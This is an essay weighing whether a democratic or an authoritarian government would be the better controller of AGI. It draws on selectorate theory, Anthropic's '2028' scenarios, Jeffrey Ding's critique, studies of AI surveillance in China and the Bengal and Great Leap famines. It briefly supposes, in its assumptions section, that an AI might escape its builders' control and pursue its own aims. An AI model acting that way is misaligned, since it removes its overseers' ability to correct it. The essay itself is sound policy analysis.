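# Would a Democratic Controller of AGI Be Better Than an Authoritarian One?

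## What is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and either country's government could end up controlling it. A common argument in AI policy is that a democracy would be safer, because elections, courts, a free press and public opinion would limit what it did with the technology, while nothing comparable would limit an authoritarian state. The usual objection is that democracies have done great harm to people who cannot vote in them. Both sides disagree about how well a government's form predicts what it would do if it controlled AGI.

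### Terms and assumptions

The controller of AGI is the government, or the people within it, whose instructions the most powerful AI follows. A president, a party committee or a security agency could control it alone, without the rest of the state. A government is democratic if voters can remove it in free elections and if courts, a legislature and a free press restrain it. It is authoritarian if voters cannot remove it and no independent court or free press restrains it. Governments can fit either description to a greater or lesser degree.

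Two further terms describe what could go wrong on a large scale. A state has a decisive advantage when it is so much more powerful than other states that none could resist it. Lock-in occurs when a ruler or a set of values becomes practically impossible to replace. Either can occur without the other. Voters in a state with a decisive advantage might still be able to replace their leaders, and a dictator might use AI to make himself impossible to remove at home while foreign rivals kept him from dominating other countries.

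The comparison rests on two assumptions, both of which could be false. The first is that the AI obeys its controller. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how this would come about. The builders of the first AGI would have to write a constitution or specification for it to follow, and the most obvious arrangement would let the project's governing board decide wherever that document was unclear or needed changing. The board would then control the AGI and its successors. If the builders fail and the AI pursues its own aims, no government is in control, and it matters much less whether the government is democratic or authoritarian (though that may have affected how carefully the builders worked).

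The other assumption is that control of AGI confers great power. The argument for it relies on an "intelligence explosion", in which AGI speeds up AI research and so quickly leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Forethought suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Forethought acknowledges that this is speculative. How far it holds depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how much the project can do without outside help. Other countries might also obtain a share of the power by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. The same note includes the possibility that bottlenecks slow everything down and competitors soon catch up. In that case,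 the controller of AGI would be one strong state among several, and its form of government would matter about as much as it does in foreign policy now.

### A government, a country and a leader

People who argue about this question are often comparing different things. Tomás B. (2025) asked a version of it on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, which governs China, and USG for the United States government.) In the replies, Erich Grunewald compared political systems, arguing that censorship and state-run media would make the world less likely to hear of accidents and reckless decisions, and that courts, voters, the press and non-profits in the United States could get in the way of someone trying to concentrate power. martinkunev wrote about the country, saying that many Americans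 believe they know what is good for everyone else and that talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AI is close to a call for global domination. Afterimage, a non-American, compared the two leaders of the day and could not see that Donald Trump cared more about the citizens of the world than the CCP did.

These are claims about three separate things: a type of government, a particular country, and whoever is in office when AGI arrives. A claim about one can be true while the matching claim about another is false. For example, democracies might handle power better than autocracies on the whole, and the American government of a given year might still handle it badly. Comparing the United States with China cannot show whether democracies handle power better, because the two countries differ in wealth, alliances, history and ideology as well as in whether they hold free elections, and any of these might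 explain a difference in conduct. Evidence about a type of government has to come from many states and periods, and evidence about a leader goes out of date when that leader leaves office. Afterimage thought the best argument for America was that someone more ethical would replace Trump in under four years. This is an argument about the system, since it relies on elections to replace him.

Mitchell_Porter, a participant in Tomás B.'s thread, doubted that the system matters much, arguing that the differences between human constitutions are almost negligible next to a superintelligence. Nobody designed the American or the Chinese system to contain agents that powerful, and accidents of culture and individual psychology might matter more. This is a fair worry about any inference from past governments to future ones, but it is strongest for the most extreme version of the second assumption. There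 will probably be a period between today's AI and a machine with godlike power when officials, judges and voters still make decisions, and those decisions could shape what follows.

### How political scientists measure democracy

Whether one state is more democratic than another is an empirical question. The most detailed attempt to answer such questions comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project run from the University of Gothenburg. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which scores every country from 0 to 1.

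The index has two ingredients. The electoral part combines five things: whether elected officials actually govern, whether elections are clean, how many people may vote, and how free people are to organise and to speak. The liberal part covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and the power of courts and the legislature to restrain the executive. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, combine the two, writing E for the electoral score and L for the liberal one, as follows:

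Liberal democracy = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

Half the weight goes to the two scores separately and half to their product, so neither can fully make up for a lack of the other. A state with perfect courts and no electoral democracy would get 0.25, and so would one with perfect elections and no legal restraint on the winner. The exponent was chosen so that a country halfway up the electoral scale with a perfect liberal score gets exactly 0.5. Coppedge and colleagues use the same compromise between adding and multiplying inside the electoral score, and they justify it with a historical example. Switzerland before 1971 restricted the vote, but the people it excluded could still join associations, protest and read independent newspapers, which made it less undemocratic than Mussolini's Italy. However, they would not call a regime without elections "democratic" in any sense.

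V-Dem's ratings depend partly on judgement. According to its *Varieties of Democracy Dataset*, about half of the indicators come from documents such as constitutions. For the other half, typically five experts rate a country's political practice and a statistical model reconciles their answers. V-Dem also sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. It classes China as a closed autocracy and the United States, as of 2025, as an electoral democracy. These groups are cruder than the scores, and two countries in the same group may be quite different. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies but say the true figure could be anywhere from 74 to 95, and they print a commentary in which four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the dividing lines arbitrary. The continuous scores are therefore the better guide for a question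 about AGI, but they are limited too. The indicators V-Dem lists under individual liberty include freedom from torture, political killings and forced labour, access to justice, and freedom of movement and religion. These concern how a state treats people living under it, so a country could score very well on them and still treat foreigners badly.

### Why a ruler would care

An index describes institutions, but it takes a theory to explain why a ruler who has to win elections would behave differently from one who does not. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) offers one. It assumes that every leader wants to stay in office, whatever else they want, and describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, which means the voters in a democracy,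 or perhaps the senior officers and party members in a dictatorship. The winning coalition is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

The leader can spend a budget on private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and jobs for supporters, or on public goods, such as the rule of law or national defence, which benefit everybody. The leader keeps whatever is left over. A challenger then makes a rival offer, and the members of the selectorate choose between the two.

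Suppose two rulers each have a budget of $1 billion. One needs 1,000 backers and can give each of them $1 million, while the other needs 50 million and can give each of them $20. If the same billion spent on clean water would be worth $100 to every resident, the thousand backers will prefer the cash and the 50 million will prefer the water. Giving 50 million people $100 each in cash would cost $5 billion, so public goods are the cheaper way for the second ruler to keep support. With these numbers, the switch comes at a coalition of 10 million, where a cash share is also worth $100. The theory is attractive as a basis for prediction because it doesn't assume that either ruler is kinder than the other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make the same argument with a budget of $1,000 and coalitions of 10 and 100.

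The size of the selectorate also affects loyalty. A challenger can promise rewards to anyone who deserts the incumbent, but may choose different supporters once in power. In the model, a deserter's chance of a place in the new ruler's coalition equals the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If 1,000 insiders come from a selectorate of a million, that chance is one in a thousand, so the insiders stay loyal and the ruler can give them less and keep more. If the coalition is half of the electorate, the chance is one in two, and the leader must work harder to keep supporters.

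In a talk published as Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita said that a secure ruler may spend the money he keeps on pet projects or civic-minded projects, or put it in a Swiss bank account. The theory doesn't predict which, because the choice depends on the ruler's preferences. He also reported that the size of the coalition has no significant effect on a country's average rate of economic growth but a large effect on how much the rate varies. Growth varies widely in small-coalition regimes, especially when the leader changes, and hardly varies in large-coalition ones. If the same holds for the use of AGI, as seems plausible, an authoritarian controller's behavior would be harder to predict than a democratic one's, because it would depend much more on who is in charge. An autocrat with AGI could be generous but would have little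 need to be.

In the same talk, Bueno de Mesquita reported that the longer leaders stay in office, the fewer public goods they provide and the more torture increases, whereas larger coalitions are associated with less torture and a freer press. He described these as quick and simple tests. Other political scientists have disputed some of the statistics in the fuller versions, and he and his co-authors have conceded part of that criticism while standing by the link between large coalitions and public goods. The direction of the effect seems better established than its size.

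### People in neither coalition

In the model, a nation consists of its residents. Some residents belong to the selectorate, some members of the selectorate belong to the winning coalition, and a public good reaches every resident. The model leaves out foreigners, so a coalition that grows from 1,000 people to 50 million still includes none. Colonial subjects are in much the same position because they have no say in choosing the government, even though they live under its rule. "Outsiders" means people whom a government affects but who have no vote in it, which includes both groups.

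A leader who depends on a large coalition has reason to please more people at home, but what pleases them may harm people abroad. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *A Political Economy of Aid*, modelled foreign aid as a trade in which a donor government pays for policy concessions. They found that the trade benefits the leaders on both sides and harms the citizens of the receiving country but not those of the donor. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, similarly explained armed intervention by what helps the intervening leader stay in office.

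Outsiders can still benefit if voters care what happens to them. *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict* (Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, 2011) presents a model in which the leader of a full democracy loses the median voter's support by attacking a country that is not hostile. Leaders of both full and limited democracies risk losing power if they fail to stand up to foreign threats, but leaders of limited democracies are not penalized for needless aggression, so in the model more democracy does not always mean more peace. Much therefore depends on whom voters see as a threat, and a race for AGI would give them plenty of reason to see foreigners as one.

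### Four questions

The theory gives a fairly confident answer about some of the controller's conduct and almost none about the rest, so it helps to put four questions to the historical record separately:

1. How does the controller treat its own citizens?
2. How does it treat outsiders?
3. Does it share the benefits of what it controls?
4. Does it stay accountable?

Selectorate theory clearly favours the democracy on the treatment of citizens, but not on the treatment of outsiders. Judging how a democracy would treat outsiders requires evidence about what voters have rewarded, punished or ignored. Whether a government would share AGI is a separate question, because it can refrain from hurting foreigners and still keep a scarce and valuable technology for its own people, who have the votes.

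Accountability here means the ability of others to find out what a ruler does, judge it and penalize the ruler for it. The other three answers depend on this one, because the case for a democratic controller assumes that the winning coalition stays large after AGI arrives, and leaders always have a motive to shrink it. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that whether leaders facing the threat of revolution suppress or extend freedoms such as assembly and information depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. AGI could change that source drastically if machines came to produce most of what a state now gets by taxing its citizens' work. In the discussion under Tomás B.'s post, a commenter called sanyer argued that whichever group inside a democracy controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over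 everyone else in the country, and that the checks that made the country a democracy would not survive.

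## Anthropic's 2028 paper and the case for a democratic lead

Most people who argue for a democratic controller want a democratic lead, in which democracies build the most powerful AI first and stay far enough ahead of China to set the terms on which other countries get it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a detailed version of this argument in May 2026. Its main ideas had appeared about two years earlier in essays by two writers who disagreed about the purpose of the lead.

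### Two essays from 2024

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show how a lead in technology can do this. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to prepare its defences. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in troops or tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

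Aschenbrenner expected billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. Each year would then bring at least a decade of progress at the old speed, so a lead of two or three years would be at least as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thought a lead that size would be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, because better sensors could find submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles. He also suggested that a lead of a few months could be decisive, but that would require even faster progress, because at ten years of progress per year a two-month lead is worth less than two years. He had in mind an intelligence explosion that goes from AGI to superintelligence in a few months.

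Aschenbrenner was equally worried about what a dictator would do at home. Robotic soldiers and police would obey one leader perfectly, which would end coups and revolts, and AI could question every citizen for signs of disloyalty. All past dictatorships ended eventually, but one with these tools might not. He preferred democracy for a reason that is unusual in this debate. He said he did not know what the right values were, and he trusted democracy because it lets a society notice and correct its errors.

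Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a related "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply of chips, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to stop competing and take the same offer. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War.

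The two plans would affect people in China very differently. Aschenbrenner wanted America to wait until it was clearly winning, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules on safety and the spread of weapons. The CCP would stay in power. Amodei wanted the coalition to weaken authoritarian governments from outside by supplying information they could not block and giving every dissident an AI adviser on peaceful resistance. He thought that without these efforts, AI might well favour autocrats, who have the most use for surveillance and propaganda.

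Both plans also make sharing benefits part of a bargain. This gives a democratic controller a selfish reason to share, which may be more dependable than generosity. But the bargain closely resembles the trade in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model of foreign aid, where the trade harms the receiving country's citizens. The bargain also gives the coalition little reason to help a country with nothing to offer.

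### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026. Donald Trump was visiting China at the time and Congress was debating export controls on AI chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic expected that by 2028 there would be AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center", and it described two ways the world might look by then.

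In the scenario Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. All the leading companies are American. When they release a model with important new abilities in 2028, China gets nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules for the technology. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, which draws more countries into the democratic coalition, and the United States can press Beijing for cooperation on AI, trade and security.

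In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China adopts AI faster than America does across its economy, armed forces and hacking operations. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres and adequate models to poorer countries, which gives the CCP influence over those markets. Authoritarian governments help write the rules for AI, and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible.

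Anthropic thinks the outcome depends mainly on compute, meaning the chips used to train and run AI. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese companies have kept up anyway by smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres and "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. It therefore asks the American government to close the gaps in its chip controls, punish distillation and promote exports of American AI.

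Anthropic has a commercial interest in all of these policies. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, a law against distillation would protect its product, and export promotion would bring it customers. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence wherever Anthropic describes what China has done or what its own technology will be able to do. It doesn't make the argument wrong, and Amodei had set out much of that argument in 2024.

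The scenarios also compare a democracy with a large lead to a democracy with a small one, which is a narrower comparison than between a democratic and an authoritarian controller. Anthropic warns in its announcement that China could overtake America, but in the detailed version of the bad scenario China is still slightly behind. Someone could agree that a CCP monopoly on AGI would be terrible and still doubt that it matters much whether the American lead is three months or eighteen.

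### The argument in steps

Put together, the essays and the 2028 paper make four claims:

1. The political system in which companies build the leading AI shapes the rules for its use.
2. AI frees autocrats from their dependence on human enforcers.
3. AI shifts military power towards whoever has the best models.
4. A large lead leaves time to make AI safe, and a small one does not.

The claim about enforcers has the most evidence, but that evidence is about much weaker AI than the AI in the claim. The claims about military power and safety depend largely on analogy and on forecasts of rapid progress.

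Anthropic mostly asserts the claim about rules. The claim has some merit, because a government can make demands of companies on its territory. China, for example, requires some companies to report software vulnerabilities to the state, which might give the CCP early access to any Chinese model that was good at finding them. But a government loses much of this influence once anyone can download and alter a model, as with the open-weight models that Chinese companies have often released. The American company Perplexity retrained one of these, DeepSeek-R1, to remove the Chinese censorship. Even if the claim is true, the rules might not be good, because a democracy with a long lead could write rules that favour itself, and foreigners would have no vote on them.

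### Enforcers and the police platform in Xinjiang

Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that an autocrat needs people to carry out his orders, and people are often unwilling to be as cruel as he would like. AI has no such limits unless its makers build them in. In selectorate theory, soldiers and police are part of the winning coalition, so a ruler who could replace them with machines would have fewer people to keep happy. Amodei did not think a balance of power between countries would solve the problem, because autocracies with equally good AI could deter each other and still repress their own people indefinitely.

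Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. The company says security agencies there used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to repress people on a scale that humans alone could not have managed. The best-known evidence comes from Human Rights Watch, which in 2019 published an analysis of an app that connected police to a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combined records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. It flagged people whose behaviour looked suspicious, including some who used an unusual amount of electricity or avoided their neighbours, and prompted officers to investigate them.

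This supports Anthropic's claim about scale. Few police forces could compare the phone records, movements and electricity use of millions of people by hand. But the platform still relied on human enforcers. Officials collected much of the data in person, officers visited the people it flagged, and guards ran the camps in which, by Aschenbrenner's count, China held a million Uyghurs. He also notes that the CCP recruits large numbers of citizens to report on their neighbours. In Xinjiang, software directed a very large and willing human workforce and made it more effective. That is a serious warning about what an authoritarian controller would do with better tools, but the machines were not doing work that people had refused to do.

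### Protests and police purchases

The best statistical evidence of how AI affects repression beyond a single region or campaign comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition across China. *AI-tocracy* uses 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. It identifies 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial-recognition AI and 28,023 contracts between those companies and public security agencies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang asked for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

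They first found that unrest led the police to buy more, with the largest increase in the quarter after the unrest. A simple correlation could mislead, because a growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but gives the police no obvious separate reason to buy software. Unrest predicted from the weather had much the same effect on purchases.

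Finding out whether the technology worked was harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A place with a lot of facial recognition may have more protests than average even if the cameras prevent some of them. Beraja and colleagues got around this by comparing how places responded to weather that favoured protest. Unrest rose less where police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible and not some general feature of places that buy a lot of technology.

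They also found that agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police, and that a larger share of the people they did hire had skilled desk jobs. This is a small-scale example of machines replacing human enforcers, as Amodei describes. But the agencies still needed officers, and the result does not show that AI let them do anything that officers had been unwilling to do.

The purchases also helped the companies innovate, so repression and innovation supported each other. The researchers studied companies whose first police contract came from an area that had just had more unrest than usual. Within two years of the contract, such a company was producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and some of these were for ordinary commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export tripled. Police contracts gave companies money and access to government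 data, such as video from street cameras, which they could use to train better systems.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China is stable mainly because of AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression. Chinese authorities control the press, which could distort the study's counts of unrest, but the researchers argue that they rarely censor news of local unrest, and the counts closely match those kept by Radio Free Asia. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so its evidence is weakest for the region where repression was worst. Because it measures unrest, it also cannot show how many people the police arrested or frightened into staying at home.

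Even so, this is strong evidence that an authoritarian government will use AI to control its citizens and that the AI helps, but weaker evidence for a democratic lead. Police in China did all this with facial recognition from the 2010s, which was far less advanced than today's frontier AI, and keeping China a year or two behind would not take that technology away. In Anthropic's good scenario, the CCP still matches the abilities of the 2028 models by 2029 or 2030. For people in China, the lead on its own delays more advanced repression by 12 to 24 months. It would prevent that repression only if democracies used the time to change how China is governed or to negotiate limits on how it uses AI, and Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere would make either less likely.

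### Sales to other governments

Anthropic also says that China's exports have helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, looked for sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021 in company announcements and news reports. They found 1,636 deals, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. China came first with 250 and the United States second with 215. They then divided the buyers by their scores on Polity, a measure of how democratic a country is, separating mature democracies from a group made up of autocracies and weak democracies. Among the 100 largest economies, the average numbers of deals per country were as follows:

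| Buyer | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Autocracies tend to be poorer and to buy different things, so the researchers also compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and drones. Relative to those products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The equivalent American figure was −1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 2 to 42 points for China and −17 to 14 for the United States. Because these ranges overlap, the evidence that China's sales tilt towards less democratic buyers is stronger than the evidence that the two countries differ.

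Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, and their elections became less fair and open around the same time. Mature democracies showed neither pattern. The timing fits Anthropic's claim, but it doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a ruler who has decided to crush the opposition might order cameras and rig an election in the same year.

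This is one of the few cases where both countries' records on the same technology can be compared directly, and it modestly favours the democracy. American companies sold mostly to other democracies, but also to some authoritarian states, including Kuwait. The researchers suggest that the companies might have favoured democracies only because democracies are richer. The numbers also cover company sales, and it's unclear how much of the pattern the companies' governments intended.

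### Military power and time for safety

Anthropic argues that AI is already changing the military balance. It says that the Chinese armed forces buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could put a new model to military use within weeks. Its best example is its own Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

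The example works well for hacking, where a new model can be useful as soon as it is running. It is less convincing for armies, which need factories, fuel, training and trust between units. The Gulf War shows that a large technological lead can be decisive, but not that two years of progress in AI would amount to 20 or 30 years of progress in weapons. That depends on whether automated scientists could design, test and build new equipment about ten times as fast as people do now. Aschenbrenner admits that unknown limits of science and various frictions might slow things down, but replies that nothing godlike is necessary, since better sensors, missiles and aircraft were enough to beat Iraq.

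On safety, Anthropic expects a close race to push companies into releasing models early and to make governments reluctant to regulate them. It adds that Chinese companies publish fewer safety evaluations than American ones. Aschenbrenner writes that in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the leading project might need to stop for six months to check that its AI was under control. That would use up a quarter of a 24-month lead or half of a 12-month one, but a project with a two-month lead would fall behind its rival.

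This shows that a lead would allow a government to be cautious, but the government might still choose not to be. In Anthropic's good scenario, several American companies are at the frontier, and each could be only weeks ahead of the next. Even if Chinese models were two years behind, these companies would still be under pressure to release early unless the American government restrained all of them at once. The lead also grows in this scenario, whereas stopping to do safety work would shrink it. Anthropic values the lead for the military strength and bargaining power it brings, as well as for the extra time it gives for safety work. A government that had come to rely on that strength and bargaining power might be unwilling to give up any of its lead.

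Anthropic wants to talk to Chinese experts about safety and thinks such talks go best when America is far ahead. This is plausible if China would otherwise see no need to negotiate, but less so if the measures that create the lead convince China that America wants to keep it weak.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the entente strategy fundamentally flawed in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. The magazine *Current Affairs* accused Amodei of presenting a simplistic contest between good democracies and bad autocracies while ignoring American aggression abroad. However, Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the CCP on his list of threats, and he wants limits on how they use it.

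### Jeffrey Ding's reply

The most detailed criticism of the 2028 paper is *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), published in ChinAI by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies affect the power of states. Ding was surprised by how little debate the paper had provoked, and remarked that many of the people best qualified to criticise it work for Anthropic or hope to.

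Ding's main objection is that technologies spread slowly. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examined more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that each took a long time to affect national power. Electricity, for example, took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. He sees no sign that China adopts technology exceptionally quickly. China has large cloud-computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. This counts against Anthropic's bad scenario, in which China makes up for slightly worse models by using them sooner.

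Ding finds the same obstacles in the most advanced work with AI. Three engineers at OpenAI built a product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent their Fridays cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the AI agents' environment and checking the results. Ding asks how long it would take an entire army or economy to make similar changes. He also notes that in January 2025 Amodei was predicting transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, and that the date is now 2028.

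He considers the choice between two scenarios false. In his view, Chinese models could match American ones without authoritarian rule spreading and becoming permanent around the world. He also does not expect the world to divide into users of American AI and users of Chinese AI. Perplexity's customers can already choose a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and most AI products combine parts from many countries.

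Ding calls the reasoning behind the scenarios technological determinism, the belief that a technology will produce a particular kind of politics wherever it goes. The internet did not bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran, though American officials once thought it would. Ding quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that Chinese internet infrastructure does not make a government more likely to become repressive if it is not already inclined that way. The trade study partly supports this view. Beraja and colleagues found no damage to elections in mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI, but elections deteriorated in weak democracies and autocracies that bought it during unrest. Many countries are weak democracies, and a leader tempted to stay in power illegally may well do so when the means are cheap and effective.

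The usual answer to Ding on timing is that AGI would spread faster than electricity did. Factories and armies were slow to adopt electricity partly because people had to redesign buildings, retrain workers and learn by trial and error. AGI could itself do much of the redesigning and retraining, and a company with enough chips can copy it immediately. It might also improve itself. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might within a year or two be able to build its successor alone. Ding concedes that such recursive self-improvement could make AI different from earlier technologies, but he writes little about it. One reader complained that he did not take seriously the prospect of a massive improvement in a short time.

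The reader's objection has merit, because Ding's history shows how quickly human organisations adapt to a new tool and is a weaker guide to a tool that could do the adapting itself. The OpenAI example will also become outdated if the models need less supervision each year. Some delays would remain however capable the AI was, because factories take time to build, generals have to trust the new systems, and legislatures have to approve the money. Ding's argument is therefore stronger for armies and economies than for software.

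Surveillance may spread faster than either. A police force can buy a facial-recognition system without reorganising an economy around it, and in China such purchases by police rose within three months of a protest. If so, even a slow transition would expose an authoritarian government's citizens to more surveillance long before its neighbours had to fear a decisive advantage.

The right policy on chips depends heavily on which timetable is correct. If AI transforms military power by 2028, the American controls only have to work for a few years, and China's later response to them matters little. If it takes ten years or more, as Ding expects from the history, China has time to build its own advanced chip industry and move its supply chains out of reach of later controls. The United States would then have given up its strongest means of pressure before it needed it.

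## Famine in Bengal and in Mao's China

The case for a democratic lead assumes that voters and a free press make a government use its power better. Famine is a good test of this because a modern government can nearly always keep its people from starving if it tries. When millions starve, either the government did not know they were starving or it put something else first.

### Sen's claim

The economist Amartya Sen saw the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he wrote that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He gave two main reasons. Rulers who face elections and opposition parties will suffer politically if they let voters starve, and newspapers make hunger known to everyone, including the rulers.

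Preventing a famine is usually affordable because famines rarely threaten the whole population. Most victims are poor people who have lost the income they used to buy food. A government can employ them on public works so that they can buy food with their wages. Sen pointed out that three poor countries, India in 1973 and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, avoided famine despite severe natural disasters.

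Sen's claim is narrower than it sounds. The word "independent" excludes colonies, so Sen could count the famines in Ireland and India under British rule as support for it, even though Britain itself had a parliament and a free press. The claim also covers only "substantial" famines, and it leaves out chronic hunger because Sen defines a famine as a sudden eruption of severe deprivation.

### The Great Leap Forward

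In 1956 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, and other planners slowed an economy that Mao Zedong's policies had overheated. Mao later forced them into humiliating self-criticisms, according to the New York Review of Books, and so he had little opposition left when he launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958. He wanted China's economy to overtake Britain's within fifteen years. The state moved labour from farms to industry, banned private markets and private stores of grain, and fed peasants in communal kitchens. It also stopped peasants from moving away, so villages depended entirely on the grain officials left them.

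*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) explains how the state decided how much grain to leave each region. Each autumn the state collected grain to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. It set each region's quota in advance from a forecast based on earlier harvests, and it took a larger share from regions it expected to produce more. Communication was too poor for it to adjust the quotas quickly when a harvest failed. False reports added to the problem. Pressure to meet unrealistic targets led to widespread fraud and intimidation, as Education About Asia's *China's Great Leap Forward* describes, and the central government later blamed local leaders for exaggerating their harvests.

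Suppose everyone needs 200 kg of grain a year. One county expects to grow 400 kg per person and another expects 250 kg, so the state sets quotas of 200 kg and 50 kg per person. Both harvests then come in 15% below expectations, matching the national fall in grain output per person in 1959. The first county grows 340 kg and keeps 140 kg, while the second grows 212.5 kg and keeps 162.5 kg. Both are short of food, but the more fertile county is worse off.

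This matches Meng and colleagues' odd finding that during the famine, and only then, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per person. They estimate that the rigid quotas account for 32–43% of the deaths. They also calculate that villages kept an average of 2,329 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest, almost three times the 804 they consider necessary to prevent mass death. The grain figures are official ones that the government corrected after Mao's death. But for villages to have kept less than 804 calories on average, the state would have had to take 73% of the harvest, several times the reported share.

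China kept exporting grain until 1961. Exports were only about 2% of production in the late 1950s, but the government had very large reserves. When it finally sent grain to the villages in 1961, it drew down those reserves by 30 million tons. That was enough to feed about 150 million people properly for a year, by Meng and colleagues' calorie figures.

Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, and the government began to respond systematically only that summer. In October, according to the London Review of Books' *Tombstone*, Mao received a frank report on mass starvation in Xinyang. Investigators went out to the provinces within a month, and by early 1961 the leadership had abandoned the Leap's policies and was importing grain. This timing suggests that honest information a year earlier could have saved millions of people. But the historian Frank Dikötter writes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*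 that Mao had been receiving many reports from the countryside. Militiamen were also arresting and beating starving people who tried to flee, so many officials must have known what was happening.

If Dikötter is right, China mainly lacked anyone who could make Mao act. AGI would do less to solve that problem than to solve the lack of accurate information. An authoritarian government with AGI could estimate every harvest accurately and adjust its quotas within days, which would prevent famines that nobody in power wanted. But this would not help people whom the ruler was willing to sacrifice.

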